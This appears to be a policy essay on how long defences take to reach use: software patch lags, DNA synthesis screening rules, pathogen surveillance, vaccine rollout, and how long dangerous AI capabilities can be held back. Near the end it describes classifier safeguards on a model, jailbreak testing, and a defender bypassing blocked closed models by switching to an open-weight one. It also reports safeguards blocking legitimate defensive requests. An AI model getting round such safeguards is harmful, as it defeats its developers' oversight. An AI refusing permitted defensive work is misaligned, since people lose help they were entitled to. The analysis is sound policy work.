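In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's own code and suggests fixes. Anthropic reports that within three weeks customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, roughly thirty times the patch rate for the open-source flaws on the dashboard.

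Part of this difference may come from the number of companies working at the same time, or from companies choosing easy flaws first. But Anthropic's main explanation, that these companies were repairing their own code, is persuasive. The engineer who confirms a flaw can often fix it the same day, without writing a report for strangers, waiting for a reply or keeping the flaw secret across several organisations. The company also pays its engineers and can tell them to drop other work. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with an unrelated job who learns of the flaw from a stranger.

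Lightwell, a joint project of IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, tries to give open-source software some of the same advantages. According to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*, the companies announced it with a $5 billion investment and more than 20,000 engineers. Customers submit the open-source components they depend on, and Lightwell's engineers prioritize these. The engineers have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. They work with AI, and people test each AI-written patch before customers get it.

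Lightwell also shortens the installation stage by backporting fixes. Suppose a bank uses a five-year-old version of a library, and the maintainers fix a flaw only in the newest version. To get the fix, the bank would have to upgrade, which might break other parts of its software and could take months to test. A backport applies just the repair to the old version, so the bank has much less to test. Lightwell delivers these fixes through the systems customers already use to obtain software, and offers them to the original open-source projects as well.

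These figures come from IBM and Red Hat, which sell the service, and are weak evidence of how long it typically takes to get from discovering a flaw to installing its fix. Lightwell's speed also depends on a great deal of paid labour. Anthropic's $4 million in donations could not buy a comparable service for the 680 projects that have received its reports, though an AGI that could do much of the engineers' work might make one far cheaper.

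### Releasing a fix

A finished fix may wait for the next scheduled release. If a project releases updates every four weeks, a fix waits two weeks on average, or half a week if releases are weekly. The OpenSSH developers now plan to release fixes more often, partly because they have seen different people find the same flaws. However, frequent releases give users more updates to test.

Developers can also shorten their own testing, at some risk. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Installing early may be a good choice for a customer under attack, but for others it could replace a flaw that nobody is exploiting with a new one, or break something important. AI-written patches can pass automatic tests and still be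 wrong, so customers who install them early are doing part of the developer's testing.

### Installing it everywhere

Microsoft released about 100 security fixes in an average month in 2025, but Hackaday reports more than 1,400 for October 2026 and nearly 1,100 for November. A single Windows update can contain many fixes, so administrators don't have to install them one by one. They still have to check that the update won't disrupt the programs their organisation relies on.

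Some fixes are hard to install because nobody knows where all the copies of the faulty software are. In November 2026 researchers announced a flaw in OpenJDK, which runs programs written in Java, earlier than planned because the details had leaked. Oracle and the OpenJDK developers released fixes the same afternoon, but installing them could take much longer. Hackaday explains that an organisation has to replace OpenJDK everywhere it is present, including inside each container image, which packages a program with its own copy of the software it needs. The usual tools for finding vulnerable libraries don't help, because the flaw isn't in a library. Administrators who can't update immediately can protect their systems in the meantime by turning off the faulty code with a start-up setting.

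Good public data on installation times are scarce. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the financial research company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Attackers may move faster. When researchers disclosed a serious OpenSSH flaw in early November, affecting mainly Alpine Linux, attackers were using it within about a week. CISA told federal agencies to patch it within three days. If Moody's measured from the release of a fix, an organisation that took three months would be exposed for about twelve weeks after attacks began.

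The three-month figure comes from a financial company rather than a government or academic study, and the OpenSSH flaw is a single case that drew attention because attackers moved quickly. Most flaws never appear on CISA's list, so an administrator with limited time can reduce a lot of the danger by fixing the listed flaws first. But a flaw is listed only after someone notices an attack, and if attackers turned patches into exploits faster, there would be less time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

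Installing fixes quickly doesn't help when attackers find the flaw first. Help Net Security reports that a group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages large numbers of virtual computers, for more than two months before the manufacturer released a fix. A customer who installed the fix within an hour of its release would still have been exposed until then. Only an earlier search by defenders would have prevented that exposure.

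### Which stages could an AGI shorten?

Suppose an open-source flaw waits six weeks for someone to confirm it, two weeks for a maintainer to read the report, two for a fix, two for the next release and 13 for a typical user to install it, for a total adoption lag of 25 weeks. Only the last of these waits comes from data (Moody's three months), and the others are illustrative. An AGI that could confirm any flaw in a day and fix it in another would cut the lag to a little over 17 weeks. Even if everything before installation took no time, a typical user would wait 13 weeks.

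Confirmation is probably the easiest stage to shorten. An AGI could reproduce each flaw, merge duplicate reports and check whether the faulty code runs in practice. Maintainers would have more reason to trust the results if they controlled the AGI checking the reports, since a company that searches for flaws benefits from reporting many. The AGI could also write the fix, adapt it for older versions and test it far more thoroughly than a volunteer has time to.

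Someone still has to accept the patch. A maintainer who approves AI-written changes without understanding them could let in a new flaw. Some projects have no active maintainer. For those, an operator could ask a group such as Lightwell to take over the repairs, or help users switch to another program.

At the installation stage, an AGI could search an organisation's computers for every copy of the faulty software and test the update on a duplicate of the organisation's systems. That would remove much of the reason for delay, but the organisation would still have to approve the update and choose when to install it. A hospital may not be able to restart a machine while patients depend on it, no matter how likely the update is to work.

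Writing software faster helps least with old equipment that owners must replace. The manufacturer SonicWall has told customers to replace its Gen 6 firewalls, which filter traffic entering a network, and to stop using them where a network meets the internet. Some other connected devices stay in service for 20 years. Owners have to find the old devices, pay for replacements and send technicians to install the new ones. An operator should therefore have the AGI identify such equipment at the start of the patching job, so that owners can order replacements while the AGI works on software that can be updated.

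## How long do biological defences take to come into use?

The small model assumed an adoption lag of three years, but few biological defences have taken about that long to come into use. About half the world's people had received a COVID-19 vaccine within two years of the virus's discovery. An American company was screening DNA orders soon after 2001, but US federal law still does not require every supplier to do so.

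### Twenty-five years of synthesis screening

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. The table shows what happened next in the United States. Most of the dates come from *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

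| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends common screening standards, and wants federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow them |
| November 2009 | Two industry groups, one of them the IGSC, adopt screening standards within weeks of each other |
| October 2010 | HHS issues voluntary guidance |
| 2018 | The White House starts a review of the guidance, which stalls until 2020 |
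| 2023 | HHS finishes the revision, which is still voluntary |
| April 2024 | The White House makes screening a condition of federal research funding, starting a year later |
| May 2025 | A new administration orders a replacement within 90 days |
| November 2026 | The replacement appears, with full force due in October 2027 |

A funding condition that advisers proposed in 2006 will take full effect almost 21 years later if the new policy keeps to its schedule. Cost was an issue from the start. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a prepared list of sequences. Critics thought it less effective than the checks many companies already ran, and its supporters had dropped it by September.

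Nobody knows how many companies screen now. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) uses a map by IBBIS that lists 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries. IBBIS knows of 69 that screen and 16 that don't, which leaves more than 900 whose practices are largely unknown. The map seems to include many businesses besides the roughly 200 that make gene-length DNA. But even if all 69 were among those 200, they would make up about a third of them, far below the 80% that IFP's contributors want.

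The IGSC has long claimed that its members hold about 80% of the gene synthesis market. RAND points out that this figure dates from 2009 and that nobody has verified it. In a more recent analysis, five large companies, all IGSC members, account for 45–50% of global sales.

Companies that screen don't always stop the orders they should. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested, shipped material that could have contributed to a dangerous virus. The test shows that good intentions and IGSC membership aren't enough to stop such orders, even if the vast majority of DNA companies are "good actors", as Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, says in a brief by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

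### Why one supplier can undo the work of many

An attacker needs only one company that sells DNA without screening orders. Suppose an attacker tries companies at random, every company that screens refuses the order, and each refusal has a 10% chance of leading the police to the attacker before the next attempt. If half of all companies screen, the attacker eventually gets the DNA 91% of the time. With 80% screening, the figure is still 71%, and with 99% it falls to 9%, so most of the protection comes from the last few companies to join. An attacker who already knows which company doesn't screen can order from it directly, and screening by the others then provides no protection.

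The calculation also shows why companies need somewhere to report suspicious orders. If 80% of companies screened orders and each refusal had a 50% chance of leading to an arrest, an attacker would succeed only 33% of the time. Suppliers told RAND that they had contacts in Britain and the United States but knew of none in the EU. They also said they didn't know what authorities did with the reports they received.

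A company that doesn't screen can also charge less and deliver sooner, so it may take customers from those that do. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because responsible companies pay for checks whose value depends on the least careful supplier. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that companies have compiled their own lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer turned down by one company may find another that doesn't flag the order.

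### The law in late 2026

The US government withdrew its 2024 rule soon after it began. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the rule's first stage was due on 26 April 2025, and the order to replace it came nine days later. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new policy as much stronger than the 2024 rule. Researchers with federal life sciences money must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers and use NIST-verified software to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. NIST will also test suppliers itself instead of relying on their assurances. An institution can lose its funding immediately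 and be ineligible for up to five years, sometimes because of one researcher's violation.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who pay for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. It also depends on NIST having the money to do its part, and a future president can change it. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in favour of such legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI as well as leaders of American DNA companies. Congress has not passed the bill.

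An American law requiring synthesis screening could have a wide effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases. Foreign suppliers that wanted their business would have to screen too, so the law might cover about half of all orders worldwide. But it would do little about a small supplier that never sells to Americans.

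The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of the Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026 health ministers agreed their position on an accompanying directive but held only a first debate on the regulation itself, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that a committee of Austria's upper house was still discussing the act in October. All the parties broadly supported its aims, but one member opposed new bureaucratic hurdles, and another cited the provinces' warning about giving the Commission more powers.

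Britain has had voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders since October 2024. When asked about a study of the costs and benefits of screening, a minister said the government is still monitoring how many companies follow the guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The UK government says in a policy paper that easier access to synthetic DNA may cause only "a small increase in biosecurity risk".

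These rules also have to deal with benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the new American policy, a federally funded laboratory can buy only a machine that won't run any job a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. The EU proposal would also require screening in these machines. Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, expects the checks to be hard to make tamper-proof. But the machines are still fairly new, so governments can still set rules before laboratories own thousands of unrestricted ones.

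### Who is watching the wastewater?

Genetic monitoring of sewage has been possible for about fifteen years. In 2011 Paul Cantalupo and colleagues sequenced the viruses in raw sewage from Pittsburgh, Barcelona and Addis Ababa and found 17 already known to infect people. In 2016 another group began collecting sewage from dozens of countries to study drug-resistant bacteria.

Routine monitoring mostly began with COVID-19 and is usually much narrower. The CDC, the American public health agency, launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. It grew to more than a thousand sites serving roughly 40% of the population, but most of its tests look for a short list of known pathogens. SecureBio's network does the broader sequencing that could reveal an unknown virus, but it covered only twenty American cities by October 2025.

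In September 2021, the CDC also began testing volunteers arriving at international airports. Within months, it found a new form of the Omicron variant about six weeks before anyone else reported it in North America. In 2023 the programme started testing for more than 30 other pathogens at some airports. Testing volunteers can't detect a disease in travellers who don't take part, but the CDC has also tested wastewater from aircraft.

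The cost is small compared with that of a pandemic. The national wastewater system cost about $125 million a year, or roughly 37 cents per American. Sequencing is also getting cheaper. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, advertised a price of about $2 per billion genetic letters for its 2022 model. At that price, reading a billion pairs of 150-letter fragments would cost about $600. Sequencing a weekly sample of that size from each of twenty cities would cost about $620,000 a year, before staff, transport and analysis.

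Governments have still found it hard to keep funding wastewater monitoring once an emergency is over. England stopped its routine COVID-19 wastewater monitoring in 2022, and Britain's PRISM programme has since had to build a new system. In 2025 the American administration proposed cutting the CDC's wastewater budget to about $25 million. By contrast, an EU directive that came into force in January 2025 requires member states to set up national arrangements for monitoring health threats in wastewater. They have until mid-2027 to put the directive into national law.

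An early warning helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose infections double every three days. If officials learn of an outbreak three weeks earlier, they can respond when there are only 1/128 as many infections. If they then spend three weeks deciding what to do, they lose the whole advantage. Something like this happened in 2020. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, but Britain didn't order people to stay at home until 23 March. Better detection in January would have made little difference to Britain unless it had also led the government to act sooner.

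London's experience with polio in 2022 was better. Health officials found related polioviruses in sewage samples taken from February onwards, announced a national incident in June and offered a vaccine dose to all children aged one to nine in August. The offer came about six months after the first of those samples, even though officials already had an effective vaccine, clinics to give it and a list of children. For an unknown virus, officials would have to rely at first on isolation, masks and clean air.

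### Two days to design, two years to deliver

The table follows Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine from its design to the point where half the world had received a dose of some COVID-19 vaccine.

| Stage | End date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the design after the genome's release | 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| Making the first doses and starting a trial | 16 March 2020 | 63 days |
| Early trials, until the start of the final one | 27 July 2020 | 133 days |
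| Final trial and American authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 144 days |
| Giving half the world's people a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine | Early November 2021 | About 320 days |

An AGI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of nearly 22 months. The last stage took almost as long as all the earlier stages combined, even though several manufacturers were supplying vaccines by then.

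Individual countries also differed greatly from the average. At the end of 2021, only about 8% of people in low-income countries had received a dose. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use. They calculated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. These are model estimates, but they show how many lives can depend on distribution after a vaccine has been developed.

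### Why clean air spreads slowly

Unlike a vaccine, an air filter doesn't need a clinical trial before people can use it. The basic methods are also old. In the late 1930s William Wells and colleagues fitted ultraviolet lamps in some school classrooms near Philadelphia to disinfect the air above the children's heads. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of the susceptible children in those classrooms caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without lamps. Trials elsewhere were less successful, partly because children also infected each other outside the classroom, such as on school buses.

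Most classrooms still don't have such lamps. One reason is that a building's owner pays to clean its air, while the benefit goes to the occupants and everyone they might otherwise infect. Owners can't easily charge higher rent for filtered air, because nobody can identify the infections a filter prevented. The lack of a required trial also causes some delay. A vaccine maker has to produce an official estimate of how well its product works, but a school choosing between filters and new textbooks may have no comparable figure.

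Existing buildings are also slow to change. In June 2020 GAO estimated that 41% of American school districts needed to replace or update heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools. ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infections in buildings in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. If a law required the standard only in new buildings, and owners replaced 2% of buildings a year, about 18% would meet it after ten years.

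### Which delays could AI shorten?

More AI research would probably help most with manufacturing and with the cost of checks. It would help with some parts of regulation, but much less with trust or international coverage.

Some defences cost the buyer money but benefit other people. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* warned that screening was becoming more expensive relative to suppliers' other costs, which pressured companies to screen less. RAND's model assumes that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, although some companies report about $20. In the study that IFP cites, AI assistance cut the cost to just over a dollar. If an AGI made checks almost free, many more companies might adopt them, but a supplier could still attract customers by skipping them. Similarly, an AGI could design a cheaper air filter, but a landlord might still have no reason to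 buy it.

Countries face a similar problem when they look for diseases. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days other governments restricted flights from southern Africa. The warning benefited the world but lost South Africa's tourist industry business. Better detection software won't help much if governments fear being punished for reporting outbreaks.

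Some regulatory delays have technical causes. In 2010 HHS decided not to produce a database of dangerous sequences beyond those already under legal control, because it thought nobody could yet compile one consistently. An AGI might remove that obstacle. It could also help vaccine developers prepare the documents that regulators need and choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail. But it would have done little to shorten the 15-month delay to the American screening policy, because officials had already written a detailed version in 2024.

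An AGI could speed up vaccine manufacturing by finding ways to get more doses from each batch, designing factories that are quicker to build and predicting shortages of ingredients. This could save months. Limited supplies held back vaccination in much of the world during 2021. People would still have to build the factories and buy specialised equipment, unless robots could do most of that work.

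**Trust.** Every adult in the United States could get a COVID-19 vaccine by late April 2021, and doses soon became plentiful, but roughly one adult in seven still hadn't had one at the end of the year. Distrust can also affect what governments fund. In August 2025 the US health department, under a secretary who had long criticised vaccines, cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. A more effective vaccine might change some minds, but people who distrust drug companies may not trust a vaccine from an AI company either.

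**International coverage.** Zakaria and colleagues report that researchers in 15 African countries had seen little or no screening by their DNA suppliers, largely because few of the countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Free screening software already exists, so better software alone won't extend screening to these countries. An AGI could help a small health ministry draft rules and train inspectors, but each government would still have to decide to make this a priority.

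### Preparing adoption in advance

An operator can start preparing for adoption before the AGI finishes a defence. Moulange suggests giving the intended users early versions of a tool and measuring whether it makes them better at their work. A defence may also go unused for lack of a buyer. Moulange mentions that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favour of a more profitable shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

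Promising to buy a defence can bring it into use sooner. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, to be paid only if companies supplied suitable vaccines at an agreed price. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder later compared the pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. They found that use of the pneumococcal vaccine in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap, but this is some of the best evidence that purchase commitments have this effect.

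Governments also made large commitments to buy vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020, for example, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Deals like this let companies expand production while trials were still running. Buyers risked spending money on vaccines that failed, but they saved months when one worked.

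Regulators can prepare too. Influenza vaccine makers change the strains in their products every year without repeating all the trials. In 2022 American regulators treated an updated COVID-19 vaccine in much the same way. They told manufacturers on 30 June which Omicron variants to include and authorised the new version on 31 August. That took two months, while the original vaccine took eleven. This was possible because the virus was closely related to one the vaccine already covered. A vaccine for a new kind of virus would need more testing, even if it used the same platform.

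Two outbreaks in Uganda show the value of a stockpile. In September 2022 the country declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, which is related to Ebola and has no approved vaccine. The first experimental doses arrived 79 days later, when the outbreak was nearly over and it was too late to test them. Some doses stayed in the country, and researchers kept trial plans ready. When another outbreak began in January 2025, they started vaccinating people four days after the declaration. The outbreak was too small to show how well the vaccine worked, but the preparation removed about eleven weeks of delay.

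Stockpiles have to be maintained, however. The United States gave out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and didn't replace most of them. Hospitals ran short in 2020. An operator could have an AGI track expiry dates and plan replacements, but a legislature would have to keep paying for them.

Mandates are the most direct answer to a free-rider problem. RAND estimates that voluntary guidance on DNA screening would bring the EU average net benefits of €193 million a year, compared with €1.1 billion if the EU made screening a condition of research funding and €4.6 billion if the law required it of everyone. These numbers come from a model and depend heavily on guesses about rare disasters, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, partly funded the study. But the large gap between a funding condition and a legal requirement makes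 sense, because a funding condition, like the new American policy, leaves attackers with other places to order. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a mandate would also make screening cheaper, by letting suppliers share the benefits of scale and compete on equal terms.

The evidence on mandates for individuals is better. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that required proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative COVID-19 test to enter places such as restaurants. Vaccination rose noticeably in countries where uptake had been low, including France and Italy, starting before the rules took effect. They found no clear effect in Germany, where uptake was already higher. A mandate therefore seems most useful where people or companies can easily comply but haven't had enough reason to.

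Governments can introduce a screening mandate in stages. Zakaria and colleagues worry that suppliers in poorer countries will give up if governments require the most advanced screening from the start. They recommend starting with basic checks of sequences and customers, then adding harder requirements as suppliers become able to meet them. An AGI developer could likewise release a simple, free screening tool early and improve it later, rather than making suppliers wait for the best possible version.

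When one group of countries prepares for a pandemic, others can end up worse off. The European Parliament recently approved a Critical Medicines Act that supports new factories and lets five or more EU countries buy medicines, including vaccines, together. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, manufacturers that accept financial support will have to give priority to the EU market. In a pandemic, that could get vaccines to Europeans sooner but make everyone else wait longer, unless the contracts also reserve some doses for countries without their own factories.

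## How long can the dangerous tasks be held back?

Software fixes often take months to reach users, and biological defences can take years. An operator who wants a defence in use before the AGI starts the task that reveals the matching offence may therefore have to wait a long time. Waiting protects people only while nobody else can supply the same offensive knowledge.

### The adaptation buffer

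In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner's suggestions include using the best models to build new cyberdefence tools, as well as preparations that don't use AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

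Toner thinks trying to hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely would be a mistake. Governments can keep track of the most powerful systems, because developers need enormous computing clusters to train them. But a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

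According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their best models private for some months, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, so that defenders start earlier. The buffer may still be too short, for instance if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner's argument covers only misuse by people, not a misaligned AGI.

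### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability that only one developer can afford soon comes within reach of others. In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware turns the money into *H*(*i*) computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, so

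*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, developers can reach the same performance for less money (the access effect) and higher performance for the same money (the performance effect).

The access effect can be very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If the cost of training a $100 million language model fell at that rate, it would reach $1 million in about three and a half years.

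Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and discover new dangerous capabilities first. They can use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had designed. Some biology tools also need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3, so postponing an AGI's general biology work wouldn't stop others from building similar tools.

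People can also get a capability without training a model themselves. A developer may publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or a thief may steal them. Once others have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. The buffer can therefore end years before a small group could afford to train such a model.

### How long is the buffer now?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough measure of the buffer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight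 model, so it was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The lower end of AISI's range comes from short, narrow tasks. On longer simulated attacks, which are closer to real attacks, the best open-weight model only matched a closed model from seven months earlier.

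These figures depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to what an attacker could do against an unfamiliar target.

Hardware requirements add some delay for small groups. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's model. The best open-weight models that fit on a single server are noticeably weaker. But an attacker could rent the hardware or pay a company that already runs the model.

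A reasonable estimate is that an open-weight model with similar abilities will be released three to seven months after a closed model's public release. The full buffer is longer if the developer used the closed model privately before releasing it.

### Which defences fit inside the buffer?

Suppose an AGI has just finished a defence that people need *L* months to adopt, and others will obtain the matching offensive knowledge in *g* months. Holding back the dangerous task can prevent at most *g* months of exposure. If *L* is longer than *g*, people remain exposed for the other *L* − *g* months. The table uses adoption lags from the previous two sections.

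| Defence | Adoption lag | Exposure left if others need 3 months | Exposure left if others need 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's fix to its own online service | Days | None | None |
| A fix to open-source software (illustrative) | About 6 months | About 3 months | None |
| A vaccine, at the pace of COVID-19 vaccination, for half the world | About 22 months | About 19 months | About 15 months |
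| Mandatory DNA screening for US federally funded research, from first proposal to full force | Almost 21 years | Almost all of it | Almost all of it |

Waiting could therefore work for much software, especially if an AGI also speeds up the repairs. It can't work for old equipment that owners take years to replace. In biology, the wait would normally end long before most people had the defence, unless officials had already prepared stockpiles, trial plans and laws.

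An open-weight model that could find something dangerous won't necessarily do so as soon as it is released, because somebody has to ask the right question and pay for the computing. This delay matters most for a virus or program that few people are studying. For a widely used browser, an operator should expect attackers to start searching the day the model is released.

### How Anthropic held back Mythos

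Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is the main recent example of such a wait. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make it generally available, citing the large increase in capabilities. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. It also needed better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

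The wait for a public version lasted nine weeks, ending on 9 June when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model, which is called distillation and could shorten the buffer. Anthropic reported that the switch to the older model affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on almost any request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing,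 although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for it to notice their use.

Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, then restored it. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for the tier that suits their work.

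In April Anthropic withheld a whole model from the public. From June it mainly withheld certain tasks and let people use the model for everything else, which is closer to a defence-first queue. Defenders were still far from finished at the June release. Maintainers had patched only 6% of the reported open-source flaws by late May, so the safeguards had to continue the protection that withholding the model had provided.

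Rivals also moved quickly. AISI found that in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, puts GPT-5.5 first among closed models on an index of general ability, with 60 points. Anthropic's best public model had 57 and the best open-weight models had 54. Anthropic was therefore behind OpenAI on that public ranking while it held back a stronger model, and this kind of commercial pressure makes long waits difficult.

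Some critics argued that other models could already find the same flaws. The security company AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models the relevant pieces of code from flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and reported that the models reproduced much of the analysis. This suggests that an attacker who knew where to look might not have needed Mythos Preview. But searching a whole program is much harder than examining the right few lines, and finding flaws was by far the hardest task for the agents in BountyBench. GPT-5.5 is better evidence for the critics' conclusion, because it suggests that Anthropic led its closest rival by only weeks.

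The nine weeks were still useful because defenders fixed some serious flaws before the public had a model of this class from Anthropic, and the company had time to build its safeguards. The independent developer Simon Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, considered the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

### What waiting costs

Holding back dangerous tasks may do the most harm in medicine. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to the older model so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. Its scientists had found that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. In one study, nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. A month's delay in finding a successful drug may mean that patients get it a month later, though most candidates never become medicines and trials take years.

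The medical technologies that Fist and colleagues list could save about 300,000 lives a month. In the small model, each month cut from the exposure window lowers the risk of a catastrophic attack by 0.15 percentage points. By this rough comparison, if a month's wait delayed all of these technologies by a month, it would save more lives than were lost to the delay only if an attack would kill more than 200 million people. If careful sorting let nine-tenths of the benefit go ahead on time, the threshold would fall to 20 million. A wait that covers all of biology is therefore much harder to justify than one that covers, say, the design of more transmissible viruses.

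Withholding knowledge from attackers can also hurt defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on open-weight models, reports that the AI company Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help during a cyberattack. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Vetting defenders in advance would help, but a small hospital may not think to apply until after an attack.

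Secrecy can cause alarm too. In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers some new results about lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the days of rumours that followed. When Anthropic published the results, a group of cryptographers found no practical break in the standards. thezvi quotes a critic who called the secrecy shameful and said it caused unnecessary panic. The complaint is fair with hindsight, but Anthropic needed outside experts to check how serious the results were, and they could hardly do that in public when the results might have been dangerous.

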